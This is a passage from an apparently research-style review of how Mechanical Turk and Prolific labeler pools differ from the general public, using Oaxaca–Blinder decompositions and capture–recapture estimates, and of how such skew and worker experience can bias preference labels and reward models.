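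$$Y_i = \alpha + \delta P_i + \gamma_1 X_{1i} + \gamma_2 X_{2i} + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is person $i$'s answer, and $P_i$ is a platform indicator, which equals 1 for a worker and 0 for a member of the national sample. The $X$ terms are the person's traits, each $\gamma$ is the change in the answer associated with a trait, $\alpha$ is a baseline, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the answer the equation doesn't explain. Without the traits, $\delta$ is the raw gap between the samples. With them, it is the gap between a worker and someone in the national sample with the same measured traits. If $\delta$ falls from 10 points to 4 when the traits are added, they account for 60% of the raw gap, and the remaining 4 points are unexplained.

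The regression has to include the platform indicator. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, illustrates why with wages. If men are better educated on average, and women earn less than men with the same education, a regression that leaves out sex will attribute to education some of the pay gap that comes from sex. Similarly, a regression that leaves out the platform could attribute to education opinions that workers hold whether or not they have degrees.

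### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

The equation above also assumes that a trait has the same effect in both samples, but a degree might go with liberal views among the public and make no difference among workers. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition allows for this by fitting a separate regression to each sample. It takes its name from Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published a version in 1973, and economists have mostly used it to study pay gaps. It splits the difference between two averages into a part due to composition, meaning the mix of people in each sample, and an unexplained part. In the version that treats the two samples equally,

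$$\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = \underbrace{(\bar{X}_A-\bar{X}_B)^{\top}\,\frac{\beta_A+\beta_B}{2}}_{\text{composition}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{\bar{X}_A+\bar{X}_B}{2}\right)^{\top}(\beta_A-\beta_B)}_{\text{unexplained gap}}$$

Let $A$ be the national sample and $B$ the workers. $\bar{Y}$ is a sample's average answer. $\bar{X}$ is a list of its average traits, such as the share of graduates, starting with a 1 for the baseline. $\beta$ is the matching list of regression coefficients, which give the baseline and the effect of each trait. The symbol $\top$ means that matching entries are multiplied and the results added.

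In an invented example with one trait, people in two samples rate the importance of religion in their lives from 0 to 10.

| | National sample | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are liberal | 30% | 50% |
| Average rating among liberals | 4 | 3 |
| Average rating among everyone else | 7 | 5 |
| Overall average | 6.1 | 4.0 |

Before any adjustment, the workers rate religion 2.1 points lower than the national sample does. Liberals rate it 3 points lower than everyone else in the national sample and 2 points lower among the workers, an average of 2.5. The share of liberals is 20 percentage points higher among the workers, which accounts for 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 points, or 24% of the gap.

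The other 1.6 points are unexplained and come from differences within each political group. In the table, liberal workers rate religion 1 point lower than other liberals do, and non-liberal workers rate it 2 points lower than other non-liberals do. The average of these two differences is 1.6 when liberals are weighted at 40%, midway between their shares of the two samples. A developer who recruited the right number of liberals would still have about three quarters of the gap.

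Instead of averaging the two sets of coefficients, one could value the extra liberals at the national rate, which would raise the explained part to 0.6 points, or at the workers' rate, which would lower it to 0.4. The choice of coefficients can make a much larger difference. Hlavac (2022), in *oaxaca*, a guide to software for the method, compares the wages of US-born and foreign-born Hispanic workers in Chicago, which averaged $17.58 and $14.57. The results imply that age, sex and education explain 54% of the gap with the foreign-born workers' coefficients, but only 6% with the US-born workers'. Anyone who reports that traits "explain" some percentage of a gap should therefore report which coefficients they used.

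Pay researchers often interpret the unexplained part of a gap as a measure of discrimination, but Jann warns that it also contains the effects of unmeasured variables. In comparisons of survey samples, these include differences in how carefully people answer.

### Politics and religion on Mechanical Turk

Levay and colleagues compared workers from 2013 with the web sample of the 2012 ANES. When they used regression to control for demographics, ideology and party, most of the political differences shrank, but 25 of the 39 remained statistically significant.

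These two results are compatible because, with about 2,000 workers in the study, a difference could become quite small and still be detectable. If there were no real differences, about two of the 39 comparisons would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so most of the 25 significant differences are probably real. The size of the remaining differences matters more to a developer than how many there are.

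Adjusting for traits such as age and politics shrank the gap in attendance at religious services by only 12.1%. That would reduce the raw gap of 25.5 percentage points to about 22. Young people and liberals tend to attend services less, but these workers attended much less often than equally young and liberal people in the national sample, so their youth and politics can't be the main reason for the gap.

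### Attitudes to AI on Prolific

Pauketat and colleagues used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, with the two samples treated equally, to compare the Prolific and Ipsos samples they surveyed in 2024. They included traditional demographics, such as age, sex, income and politics, along with exposure to AI in products and stories, and direct experience with AI. The last column of the table below converts their percentages into points on each scale. The mind perception scale has a much wider range than the others.

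| Scale | Ipsos | Prolific | Raw gap | Explained by measured traits | Unexplained gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | 45.61 | 40.62 | 4.99 | −44.35% | 7.20 |
| Moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 4.3% | 0.41 |
| Treatment of sentient AI | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.19 | −120.1% | 0.42 |
| Caution about sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.31 | 7.6% | 0.29 |
| Activism for sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.23 | −110.6% | 0.48 |
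| Perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.25 | −40.1% | 0.35 |

The measured traits left 95.7% of the gap in moral concern unexplained. They explained the largest share of the gap for caution, but that share was less than a tenth.

The negative percentages mean that the measured traits should have produced a gap in the opposite direction. People with more exposure to AI tended to perceive more mind in it, and Prolific participants had more exposure. Based on all the traits together, the Prolific sample should have scored about 2.2 points higher than the Ipsos sample on mind perception. It scored 5 points lower, which leaves 7.2 points unexplained by the traits. On the treatment scale, it should have scored 0.23 points higher but scored 0.19 points lower, so the unexplained part is more than twice the raw gap.

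Prolific participants know AI unusually well, but admitting only those with little exposure to it would probably move the results further from the Ipsos sample on four of the six scales, including moral concern. Pauketat and colleagues also weighted both samples to the census, which narrowed none of the six gaps and widened the one for perceived threat from 0.25 to 0.30.

The most extreme percentages need some caution because any contribution looks large as a percentage of a small raw gap. The published breakdown also has no standard errors, which Jann considers indispensable for interpreting a decomposition. Income, which may have been reported differently in the two samples, contributes −38% on the activism scale. Without it, the total would still be about −73%, so income does not account for the overall pattern.

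Most of the gaps are also modest. Judging by the standard errors of the weighted comparisons, the gap in moral concern is a little under half a standard deviation, and the other five are about 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations.

Part of the unexplained gap might come from careless answering rather than differences in opinion. If some Ipsos respondents agreed with statements without reading them, the Ipsos sample would score higher on both sympathy for AI and fear of it, which it did. More information about the Prolific participants' backgrounds would not explain that part of the gap.

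### Why the two analyses differ

The subject of the questions probably explains much of the contrast. A trait contributes to the composition part only if the samples differ on it and it predicts the answer. Party and ideology predict opinions on taxes or guns quite well, so a surplus of liberals shifts the average a lot, and adjusting for it removes much of the gap. They seem to predict moral concern for AI poorly, since politics accounted for only 1.7% of the gap in that concern.

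The religion result from 2013 supports this explanation. Adjustment explained far less of the difference in religion than of the differences in politics, even though both comparisons used the same workers, benchmark and controls. Differences between platforms or years therefore can't account for the gap between the two results.

Controlling for ideology is also especially likely to shrink differences in political opinion, because people who call themselves conservative are partly summarizing their views on particular issues. Levay and colleagues' results suggest that conservative workers held roughly the opinions one would expect of conservatives, but they don't explain why there were so few conservatives. Census traits don't fully explain it either, since Cohen and colleagues found that crowdsourced participants were more liberal than the public even at the same age and education. A developer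 concerned about political opinions would therefore gain more from party or ideology quotas than from another census quota. But omitting ideology can't explain the AI result, because Pauketat and colleagues included political orientation.

Prolific's quotas may explain some of the contrast. The Mechanical Turk workers of 2013 were much younger than their benchmark, so adjusting for age could narrow the gaps considerably. Prolific had already matched its sample on age and sex, so adjusting for those traits could have little effect. But the samples still differed in education, ideology and experience with AI, so adjustment might have been expected to narrow the gaps more than it did.

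The platform and the year are harder to rule out, because neither analysis covered both political opinions and attitudes to AI on both platforms. At least some evidence suggests that earlier crowdworkers, like Prolific participants, were familiar with technology. Shaw and Hargittai (2021), in *Do the Online Activities of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Mirror Those of the General Population?*, compared about 1,200 workers with 1,512 members of a national panel in the summer of 2016. The panel, run by the research organization NORC, was designed to represent American adults, and its members also answered online.

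| | Mechanical Turk | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Facebook | 84% | 80% |
| Uses Twitter | 65% | 27% |
| Uses Reddit | 73% | 12% |
| Has signed an online petition | 50% | 35% |
| Mean hours a week on websites | 24 | 14.7 |
| Mean internet skills (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.4 |

These are raw differences, and the workers' youth presumably accounts for some of them. Education can't account for much of the Reddit gap. Graduates made up 56% of the workers and 43% of the panel, so even if every graduate used Reddit and nobody else did, education alone would produce only a 13-point gap, compared with the 61-point gap in the survey. Spending a lot of time online, which a census doesn't record, may affect both whether people join a platform and how they answer.

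The size of the differences also depends on the benchmark. Shaw and Hargittai cite a 2017 study by Redmiles and colleagues in which 96.7% of Mechanical Turk workers used social media, compared with 90.7% of an online panel and 73.7% of people surveyed by telephone. The Ipsos sample also came from online panels, so the unexplained gap between Prolific participants and the whole public could be larger or smaller than the one Pauketat and colleagues found.

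### Workers of the same party or religion

Another approach is to compare workers with other people in the same group, such as Catholic workers with other Catholics. *The (Non) Religion of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Lewis, Djupe and colleagues, 2015) compared five Mechanical Turk samples with a student sample and the 2012 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. The Mechanical Turk samples consistently had too many nonreligious people and too few Catholics and evangelical Protestants. Among people who identified with a religion, the researchers found many similarities to the general population, and a few important differences, in how religious people were and how that related to their party.

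This is more encouraging for developers than the persistent gap in religious attendance found by Levay and colleagues. The two findings are consistent because age, education and party are poor substitutes for information about religion. If religious workers are broadly similar to other religious people, a project could correct much of the skew by asking about religion and recruiting enough Catholics and evangelicals, but probably not by matching on census traits alone.

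Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner (2015) examined whether liberals and conservatives on Mechanical Turk resemble those elsewhere. Shaw and Hargittai cite their article among several evaluations of the platform. They say these evaluations tend to find that the samples are demographically unrepresentative but reproduce earlier findings about many beliefs and personality traits.

Reproducing a finding usually means finding the same relationship between two variables, not the same average. Suppose conservatives score 2 points higher than liberals on respect for authority, both in a national sample and among crowdsourcing workers. That would be enough for a psychologist studying ideology. But if both groups of workers scored a point lower than their counterparts in the national sample, a developer who recruited liberal and conservative workers in the right proportions would get an average that was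 a point too low. In the decomposition, the effect of ideology would be the same in both samples, and the whole unexplained gap would be in the baseline.

Platform workers can also differ from other people in the same demographic group. In the 2012 comparison, older workers were more liberal than other older people, so giving them extra weight would correct the sample's age distribution but leave the sample too liberal.

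The decomposition often can't identify which traits have these unusual effects. Jann shows that the share of the unexplained gap attributed to a trait, rather than to the baseline, depends on where the trait's scale starts. Political ideology has no natural zero, so renumbering its scale from 1–5 to 0–4 would change the share attributed to ideology without changing anyone's answers or the total unexplained gap.

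### How far adjustment can go

Levay and colleagues concluded that Mechanical Turk workers don't appear to differ from the public in fundamental ways that researchers can't measure. They therefore advise researchers to record the traits on which workers are unusual and control for them. The evidence on political opinions mostly supports their view. Their advice suits experimenters particularly well, since an unrepresentative average matters less in experiments.

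Their conclusion is harder to extend to other subjects. It came from questions asked on one platform in 2013, most of them about politics, and it already fit attendance at religious services poorly. The Prolific analysis then found large unexplained gaps on a topic the earlier study hadn't covered. Traits that researchers could have measured but didn't, such as personality, may explain some of the unexplained differences. Openness to experience, for example, tends to go with liberal policy positions and might also make people more willing to join a research platform.

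Adjustment also requires enough people from the underrepresented groups. Anthropic's red-team survey had only two people aged 65 or older. Matching that group's share of American adults would mean counting each of them as nearly 12 people, so the result would depend heavily on those two people's opinions. Regression can estimate older workers' answers from those of younger workers, but it assumes that the trend continues into ages where there is almost no data.

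Both analyses could measure an unexplained gap only because a national sample had answered the same questions. Developers who buy preference labels rarely have such a sample. To measure how much of a platform's skew in preferences remains after adjusting for measured traits, a developer would need to show the same pairs of responses to a national sample, preferably one drawn at random, and record the same traits for both groups.

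## Participation records and tests of experienced workers

Most people have never been paid to judge chatbot responses, while many platform workers have completed thousands of paid tasks. Adjusting for age, education or party does not remove this difference. Researchers call someone who has already seen the same or similar tasks, questions or manipulations a non-naive participant. On Mechanical Turk, non-naive participants did far more than a proportional share of the work, and in some experiments they behaved differently from newcomers. There is much less evidence that practice changes how people choose between chatbot responses.

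### Why the same workers keep appearing

Psychologists who pooled the records of 132 academic studies found that the studies shared many workers. Although Amazon advertised more than 500,000 registered workers, only 7,498 had made the 16,408 submissions. The busiest 1% of those 7,498 made 11% of the submissions, and the busiest 10% made 41%.

When the same psychologists surveyed about 300 workers, the busiest reported spending no more hours on the site than the rest, but they were especially likely to follow particular requesters. Of all the workers surveyed, 55% kept a list of favorite requesters, and more than half of those lists included academics. The survey came from a new account and stayed up for three days, so nobody could have been following that account. Even so, workers from the busiest tenth of the earlier pool made up about a quarter of the respondents.

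Later records show even more concentration. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) used data from TurkPrime, now CloudResearch, on more than 100,000 studies. The most active 5.7% of workers, fewer than 5,000 Americans in a typical year, completed 42.2% of the tasks. The 72.4% of workers who had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks did 12.3% of the work.

### Estimating the pool by capture–recapture

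Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and fishing again. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the lake the first catch was. Worker IDs serve as the marks on a crowdsourcing platform. Suppose a laboratory runs two studies of 500 people each and finds 50 people in both. One in ten of the second sample was in the first, so the first 500 were probably about a tenth of the pool, which implies a pool of about 5,000. In general,

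$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two samples, $m$ is the number of people in both, and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated pool.

Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, analyzed records of 114,460 sessions by 33,408 workers in studies run by seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia between January 2012 and March 2015. They used a model that allows workers to arrive and leave, and estimated that an average laboratory could reach about 7,300 people in any three months. All seven laboratories together could reach only about 11,800, because their pools overlapped. Of the workers observed, 36% had taken part in studies by more than one laboratory.

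If two developers each hired 500 labelers at random from a pool of 7,300, about 34 people would work for both. The overlap in labels could be much larger, because the people most likely to work on both projects also do the most work. Two preference datasets from the same platform are therefore not fully independent evidence of what people like.

Better-paid tasks did not draw from a larger pool of workers. The estimated pool was 8,400 workers for the worst-paid quarter of tasks and 6,200 for the best-paid. The estimate rose with batch size, from 3,400 for the smallest batches to 11,400 for the largest. Stewart and colleagues suggest that active workers take new tasks quickly and crowd out everyone else, which would explain both results. But the researchers didn't assign pay or batch size at random, so other differences between the studies could have contributed.

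### How unequal activity hides workers

The simple formula assumes that nobody leaves between the two samples and that everyone is equally likely to take part. Departures reduce the overlap and make the pool look too large. Unequal activity makes the pool look too small, and this was a much more serious problem on Mechanical Turk.

If half of each 500-person sample comes from 1,250 heavy users and the other half from 60,000 occasional ones, about 50 heavy users will appear in both samples (250 × 250 / 1,250), but only about one occasional user will. The formula then gives an estimate of about 4,900 people, although more than 61,000 could have taken part.

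Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, work out the size of this error. If $a$ is a worker's tendency to take part and $N$ the true pool, then on average

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(a)/\mathrm{E}(a)^2}$$

where $\mathrm{E}(a)$ is the mean tendency and $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ its variance. This works out to the same quantity as the number of equally busy workers calculated earlier for Anthropic's red team. The simple estimate is therefore a poor count of the people on a platform but a fairly good measure of how repetitive its samples are.

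Difallah and colleagues estimated the number of workers by posting a 30-second survey every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. It paid five cents, and each worker could take it once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers. In April 2015, 2,812 people answered, and in June 2,828 did, with 593 answering in both months. Multiplying the two monthly counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of about 13,400 workers. A model that allowed for workers leaving but assumed they were all equally active gave about 12,000. Many workers answered only once and others almost every time, whereas 12,000 equally active workers producing roughly 3,000 responses a month would typically have answered in about seven of the 28 months.

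The researchers then fitted a distribution of activity to this pattern and estimated from this fit that 78% of the workers had never taken the survey, which raised the estimated total to about 178,800. Two other methods gave totals of at least 97,600 and about 125,000 to 130,000. Yet only about 2,450 workers were available at any given time, according to Difallah and colleagues.

Frequent and rare respondents showed no detectable difference in gender, household income or household size, though older people tended to answer slightly more often. Indian workers were considerably more likely to take part, so the raw figures overstated their share. The findings on income and gender give some reassurance about those figures in surveys of Mechanical Turk, but the questionnaire didn't ask about education, religion or politics.

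### Turnover

A few thousand people do most of the work in any one year, but many of them are gone a few years later. Stewart and colleagues estimated that half of a laboratory's pool left within about seven months. Difallah and colleagues estimated that half of the whole platform's workers left within 404 days. Both estimates could be right if some workers stop taking one laboratory's studies but stay on the platform.

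If workers left Mechanical Turk with a half-life of 404 days, fewer than 1% of those present in June 2013, when Levay and colleagues ran their survey, would have remained when Anthropic's red-teaming began in November 2021. The true share was probably higher, since committed workers presumably leave more slowly than people who try the site for a week. But a skew that lasted through those years, such as the surplus of graduates, must have come mainly from the kinds of people who kept joining and staying, rather than from one unusual group of individuals.

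### Workers the usual filters exclude

Robinson and colleagues argue that researchers had not exhausted Mechanical Turk's pool of workers. They counted 250,810 workers who had completed at least one task through TurkPrime, including more than 226,500 in the United States. Between 80,000 and 85,000 Americans were active each year, and more than half of those were new. They attribute researchers' repeated encounters with the same workers mainly to the requirement of a 95% approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks, which excluded about 35% of workers.

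The company sold tools for recruiting on Mechanical Turk, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion. In *How Many Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Are There in 2019?*, published on the company's website, Moss and Litman presented the figures as grounds for optimism about the platform. The counts themselves are hard to dispute because they come from records of people who did tasks, not from estimates.

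In their first experiment, Robinson and colleagues opened a study to everyone, with no filters. Of the roughly 250 people who took it, only seven had completed fewer than 100 tasks, and 63% had completed at least 5,000. Removing the filters hardly changed who took part, so something else must have mattered more. To recruit newcomers, researchers had to exclude experienced workers. One possible explanation Robinson and colleagues raise is that experienced workers use software to claim good tasks quickly, but this is less certain than the counts.

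Robinson and colleagues recruited a group of people who had each completed fewer than 50 tasks and compared them with a group recruited under the usual filters. They repeated the comparison almost a year later. The first study had about 250 people in each group and the second about 150.

| | Usual filters, first study | Newcomers, first study | Usual filters, second study | Newcomers, second study |
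|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 48.2% | 30.6% | 51.7% | 44.0% |
| Republican | 20.2% | 20.4% | 17.9% | 17.3% |
| Christian | 38.4% | 53.8% | 34.4% | 50.7% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 46.7% | 29.5% | 51.6% | 29.4% |
| College degree (two-year or higher) | 59.2% | 63.8% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Passed all four attention checks | 81.2% | 78.6% | 90.7% | 78.8% |
| Average time taken | 12.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 12.2 minutes | 18.7 minutes |

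The religious difference is large and appears in both studies. These results also extend the evidence on religion beyond 2013. Even in the late 2010s, barely more than a third of workers recruited in the usual way were Christian. Newcomers were much closer to the public, so a developer who required a long work history was probably worsening the religious skew without knowing it.

The political differences are less clear. Newcomers were less likely than experienced workers to be Democrats, though the gap in the second study is small enough to be due to chance. They were no more likely to be Republicans, and many said they had no party preference, which experienced workers almost never did. Newcomers were also somewhat more educated, so recruiting them would not have corrected the surplus of graduates.

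Newcomers signed up as quickly as experienced workers, and their answers to a long personality questionnaire were at least as consistent. Robinson and colleagues therefore suggest excluding people who have completed more than 5,000 tasks, or reserving 70% of places for those who have completed fewer than 1,000. They expect experienced workers to be better suited to tasks lasting an hour or more, but had no data on such tasks. Long conversations with a chatbot might well be among these.

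### What happens when people repeat an experiment

In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues, 2015), people who had completed 12 tasks for a large replication project repeated them a few days, a week or a month later, some in the same experimental condition and others in a different one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, the average effect fell from 0.82 to 0.63 standard deviations, a drop of 23%. It fell most for people who switched conditions. The researchers had no direct evidence of the cause, but people who have seen both versions of a question may work out what the experiment is about or try to be consistent with their earlier answer.

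Other experiments work just as well when people repeat them. Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, ran nine well-known tasks on perception, memory and language twice on the same Mechanical Turk workers, three or four days apart. In one task, people identify a letter while ignoring the letters on either side, and respond faster when those letters match it. Each experiment had 160 participants, half of whom saw new material the second time. All nine effects were just as strong the second time, although people often responded faster.

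Zwaan and colleagues had chosen effects known to be robust, so the result doesn't show that experience is harmless in general. Their explanation is that each participant saw every condition and couldn't easily tell what the task was for, so remembering it gave them no basis for changing their answers.

Experience has a larger effect in cooperation games. Typically, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Giving helps the group but costs the giver money. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, describe earlier findings that people give more when they must decide quickly, and that experience of such games undermines this effect. Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, offer the explanation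 that people's first impulse comes from daily life, where cooperating usually benefits them, and that thinking it over moves them toward what pays in the game. Someone who has played many times may have acquired a different first impulse.

Rand and colleagues pooled their own time-pressure experiments in 2014 and found that participants' previous experience explained part of the variation in the effect of time pressure. People choose how many studies to take, so experienced workers could have differed from others before they gained that experience. Stewart and colleagues note that cooperation on Mechanical Turk declined over time and suggest experience as a possible cause, but the workforce was also changing.

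### Practiced answers to familiar questions

The clearest evidence of memorized answers comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. In the studies by Robinson and colleagues, workers recruited in the usual way averaged about two correct answers out of three on the full test, while newcomers averaged 1.28 in one study and 0.83 in the next. At least three quarters of the experienced workers said they had seen the test before.

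Woike (2019), in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, changed the bat-and-ball problem to test whether workers were reasoning or remembering the answer. About 480 workers read a version in which the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 10 cents. Only 83.5% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% on similarly easy problems in other research. Another 13.3% answered 5 cents, which is the solution to the original version. Workers who answered 5 cents had completed far more tasks than those who answered correctly, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. When Woike asked for the price of the bat instead of the ball, 57% of workers gave one of the usual answers for the ball.

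Woike reviews several large studies in which scores rose with exposure to the test but still predicted much the same things. In one, people's first and last scores correlated at 0.81. Good reasoners tended to stay ahead of poor ones, even though the average had become too high. For a developer who wants to know what share of people prefer a response, a shift in the average is a more serious problem than a change in ranking.

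Experienced workers may also pass attention checks more often because they have learned to recognize trick questions. In the second study by Robinson and colleagues, they passed all four checks more often than newcomers did. Some of the difference could also reflect greater care, since the busiest workers, when surveyed, were more likely than others to be alone and less likely to be watching television. But Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study that found substantial inattention even among workers with the Masters badge, at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate.

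### Experienced participants on other platforms

Experience with similar studies is common on Prolific too. In *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Oppenlaender, Milland and colleagues (2020) asked 323 people from Mechanical Turk and Prolific whether they had done creativity studies there before, such as listing unusual uses for an object. Only 25.4% said no, and the rest answered "yes" or "maybe". However, the recruitment rules favored experienced people, including a requirement of 1,000 completed tasks on Mechanical Turk.

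In more recent records, the 408 Prolific participants whom Sehgal and colleagues studied had made an average of almost 1,750 submissions each, though people who agree to share their ChatGPT histories may be more active on the platform than most. A developer who excludes frequent participants may get a more typical group but less careful work, given the trade-off that Stagnaro and colleagues found.

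CloudResearch's *Connect* reports that the company retired its Mechanical Turk toolkit on the day the marketplace closed. Workers who moved to a new platform kept their habits, but a filter based on tasks completed there would count them as beginners despite their years of practice.

### What may carry over to preference labels

None of these experiments asked people to choose between chatbot responses. A preference task resembles the tasks that Zwaan and colleagues found robust in that the worker sees both options, but it differs in that its purpose is obvious and people can apply a deliberate strategy. Neither their result nor the 23% decline found by Chandler and colleagues necessarily applies to preference labeling.

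The incentives are easier to analyze. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a labeler who either considers a pair carefully or picks at random to save effort. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first response and the labeler is careful on a share $c$ of pairs, the first response wins with probability

$$cp + \frac{1-c}{2}$$

If 80% of people prefer the first of two responses, and labelers choose carefully 70% of the time and at random otherwise, the first response wins 71% of the time. Random choices shrink the measured majority but don't reverse it.

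A practiced worker might use a shortcut instead of choosing at random. Suppose 40% of people would prefer the longer of two responses, and workers judge 70% of pairs carefully but pick the longer response in the rest. The longer response then wins 58% of the time (0.7 × 40% + 30%), and a reward model trained on these labels would learn to favor it even though most people prefer the shorter one.

Paying per task rewards such shortcuts. In the first study by Robinson and colleagues, everyone received a dollar, which came to about $4.70 an hour for experienced workers and $3.40 for newcomers. The experienced workers may have been faster because they were familiar with the questions, so the gap doesn't prove that they took shortcuts. On a preference task, though, reading both responses to the end takes most of the time, so a worker who judges from the first few lines earns more per hour.

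Approval scores give workers a reason to please the requester, because a rejection can make them ineligible for better tasks. Since a preference has no correct answer, the safest choice is the one the reviewer would make. Over time, workers from varied backgrounds could come to label alike, which would weaken the effect of their demographic skew but bias the labels toward the requester's taste. This pressure may be mild in practice. Robinson and colleagues could confirm an approval rate of at least 95% for all but four people in their unfiltered sample, which suggests that requesters rarely rejected work.

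Liu and colleagues argue that comparing labelers with an expert works poorly for preferences, because people can legitimately disagree. They propose checking whether labelers agree with themselves. This check is fairer to someone with unusual tastes, but a worker who always picks the longer response would pass easily. They also compare two kinds of bonus, one paid only above a quality threshold and one that rises steadily with measured quality. As the developer checks more labels, the loss from imperfect monitoring shrinks faster with the steadily rising bonus. Mechanical Turk's choice between approving and rejecting a submission was closer to the threshold bonus, and unless a requester added a bonus, a worker gained nothing by doing better than approval required.

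Familiarity with chatbots is already common on Prolific and could also affect labeling. By analogy with the altered bat-and-ball question, a person who has labeled thousands of responses might react to familiar wording and miss what is different about an answer. Practice could equally make that person better at spotting errors.

Developers could test this by mixing pairs from the first week of a project into later weeks and comparing each worker's two sets of choices. They would also need to show the same pairs to new recruits at the later date, because opinions about chatbots may change among people who have never labeled anything.

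## How a skewed pool changes preference labels

A labeler pool with too many Democrats changes a preference dataset only where Democrats and Republicans choose differently. If 80% of each group would pick the same answer to a cooking question, any mix of the two will pick it 80% of the time. The error in the labels depends on both how skewed the pool is and how much the groups disagree about a particular pair of responses.

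### Skew multiplied by disagreement

Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the population and supplies a share $q_g$ of the labels, and a share $m_g$ of its members prefer response A to response B. Assume for now that labelers choose as the rest of their group would. The pool then picks A at a rate of $\sum_g q_g m_g$, while the population would pick it at a rate of $\sum_g p_g m_g$. The difference is

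$$\text{pool rate} - \text{population rate} = \sum_g (q_g - p_g)\,m_g$$

Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so a surplus of one group comes with an equal shortage among the others. If every group has the same $m_g$, the effects of the surplus and the shortage cancel out. With two groups, the formula reduces to $(q_1 - p_1)(m_1 - m_2)$, which is the skew multiplied by the disagreement.

In the 2013 survey by Levay and colleagues, Democrats were 76% of the workers who belonged to one of the two main parties, compared with 55% in the benchmark. If each worker supplies the same number of labels, Democrats' share of the labels is 20.8 percentage points too high, and every 10 points of difference between the parties' preference rates shifts the overall rate by about 2.1 points. The table applies this to two pairs of responses, using the real party shares and invented preference rates.

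| | Two wedding toasts | Two answers about the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who prefer A | 60% | 70% |
| Republicans who prefer A | 50% | 20% |
| Rate with the benchmark's party mix | 55.5% | 47.6% |
| Rate with the workers' party mix | 57.6% | 58.0% |

The toast labels are almost right. On the minimum wage, most of the population would choose B, but most of the labels favor A.

A reversal like this requires a fairly even split in the population. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans preferred A, the skew would raise A's share from 71% to 75% without changing the winner. Even if every Democrat chose A and every Republican chose B, the error could not exceed 20.8 points.

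Leaving out people who belong to neither party makes the error look bigger. They were 39% of the 2013 workers and about 35% of the benchmark. If 45% of them preferred A on the minimum wage, the population's rate would be 46.7% and the workers' 52.9%. The majority would still flip, but the gap would be 6.2 points instead of 10.4.

The same multiplication works for other traits measured in the surveys.

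| Trait and sample | Skew | Error for each 10 points of disagreement | Disagreement that produces a 5-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a bachelor's degree, Mechanical Turk 2013 | 15.5 points | 1.6 points | 32 points |
| Democrat rather than Republican, Mechanical Turk 2013 | 20.8 points | 2.1 points | 24 points |
| Attends religious services, Mechanical Turk 2013 | 25.5 points | 2.6 points | 20 points |
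| Has talked with an AI or robot, Prolific 2024 | 35 points | 3.5 points | 14 points |

Adding these errors together would count some people twice, because the traits overlap. Some of the surplus Democrats also account for part of the shortage of churchgoers.

### Majority votes

A developer who distrusts single judgments might ask three people about each pair and keep the majority's choice. This helps when a labeler clicks the wrong button, but it makes a skew worse. If each labeler independently picks A with probability $m$, at least two of three will pick it with probability

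$$m^3 + 3m^2(1-m)$$

On the minimum wage, A would win 46.3% of majority votes among three people drawn from the population and 61.9% among three workers. Using the majority of three votes instead of a single vote widens the gap between the two groups from 10.4 to 15.5 points.

The makeup of the panels explains some of this. With the 2013 party shares, 44% of three-worker panels would contain only Democrats, compared with 17% of three-person panels drawn from the benchmark. Republicans would hold a majority on 15% of the worker panels and 42% of the benchmark panels.

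Larger panels make the problem even worse. With 101 people voting on each pair, A would win about 95% of the time among workers and 31% among the population. The vote is then a very reliable measure of what most workers prefer, which doesn't help a developer who wants to know what the public prefers. So agreement among labelers is weak evidence that a dataset represents anyone else.

### From labels to reward scores

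Most reward models turn preference rates into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Rearranging the formula shows that this difference is the log-odds of the preference:

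$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{m}{1-m}$$

An even split gives a difference of zero, and a positive difference means that more people prefer A. For the minimum-wage answers, the population's choices imply a difference of −0.10 and the workers' choices a difference of 0.32. The reward model therefore learns to score A above B when it should score B above A.

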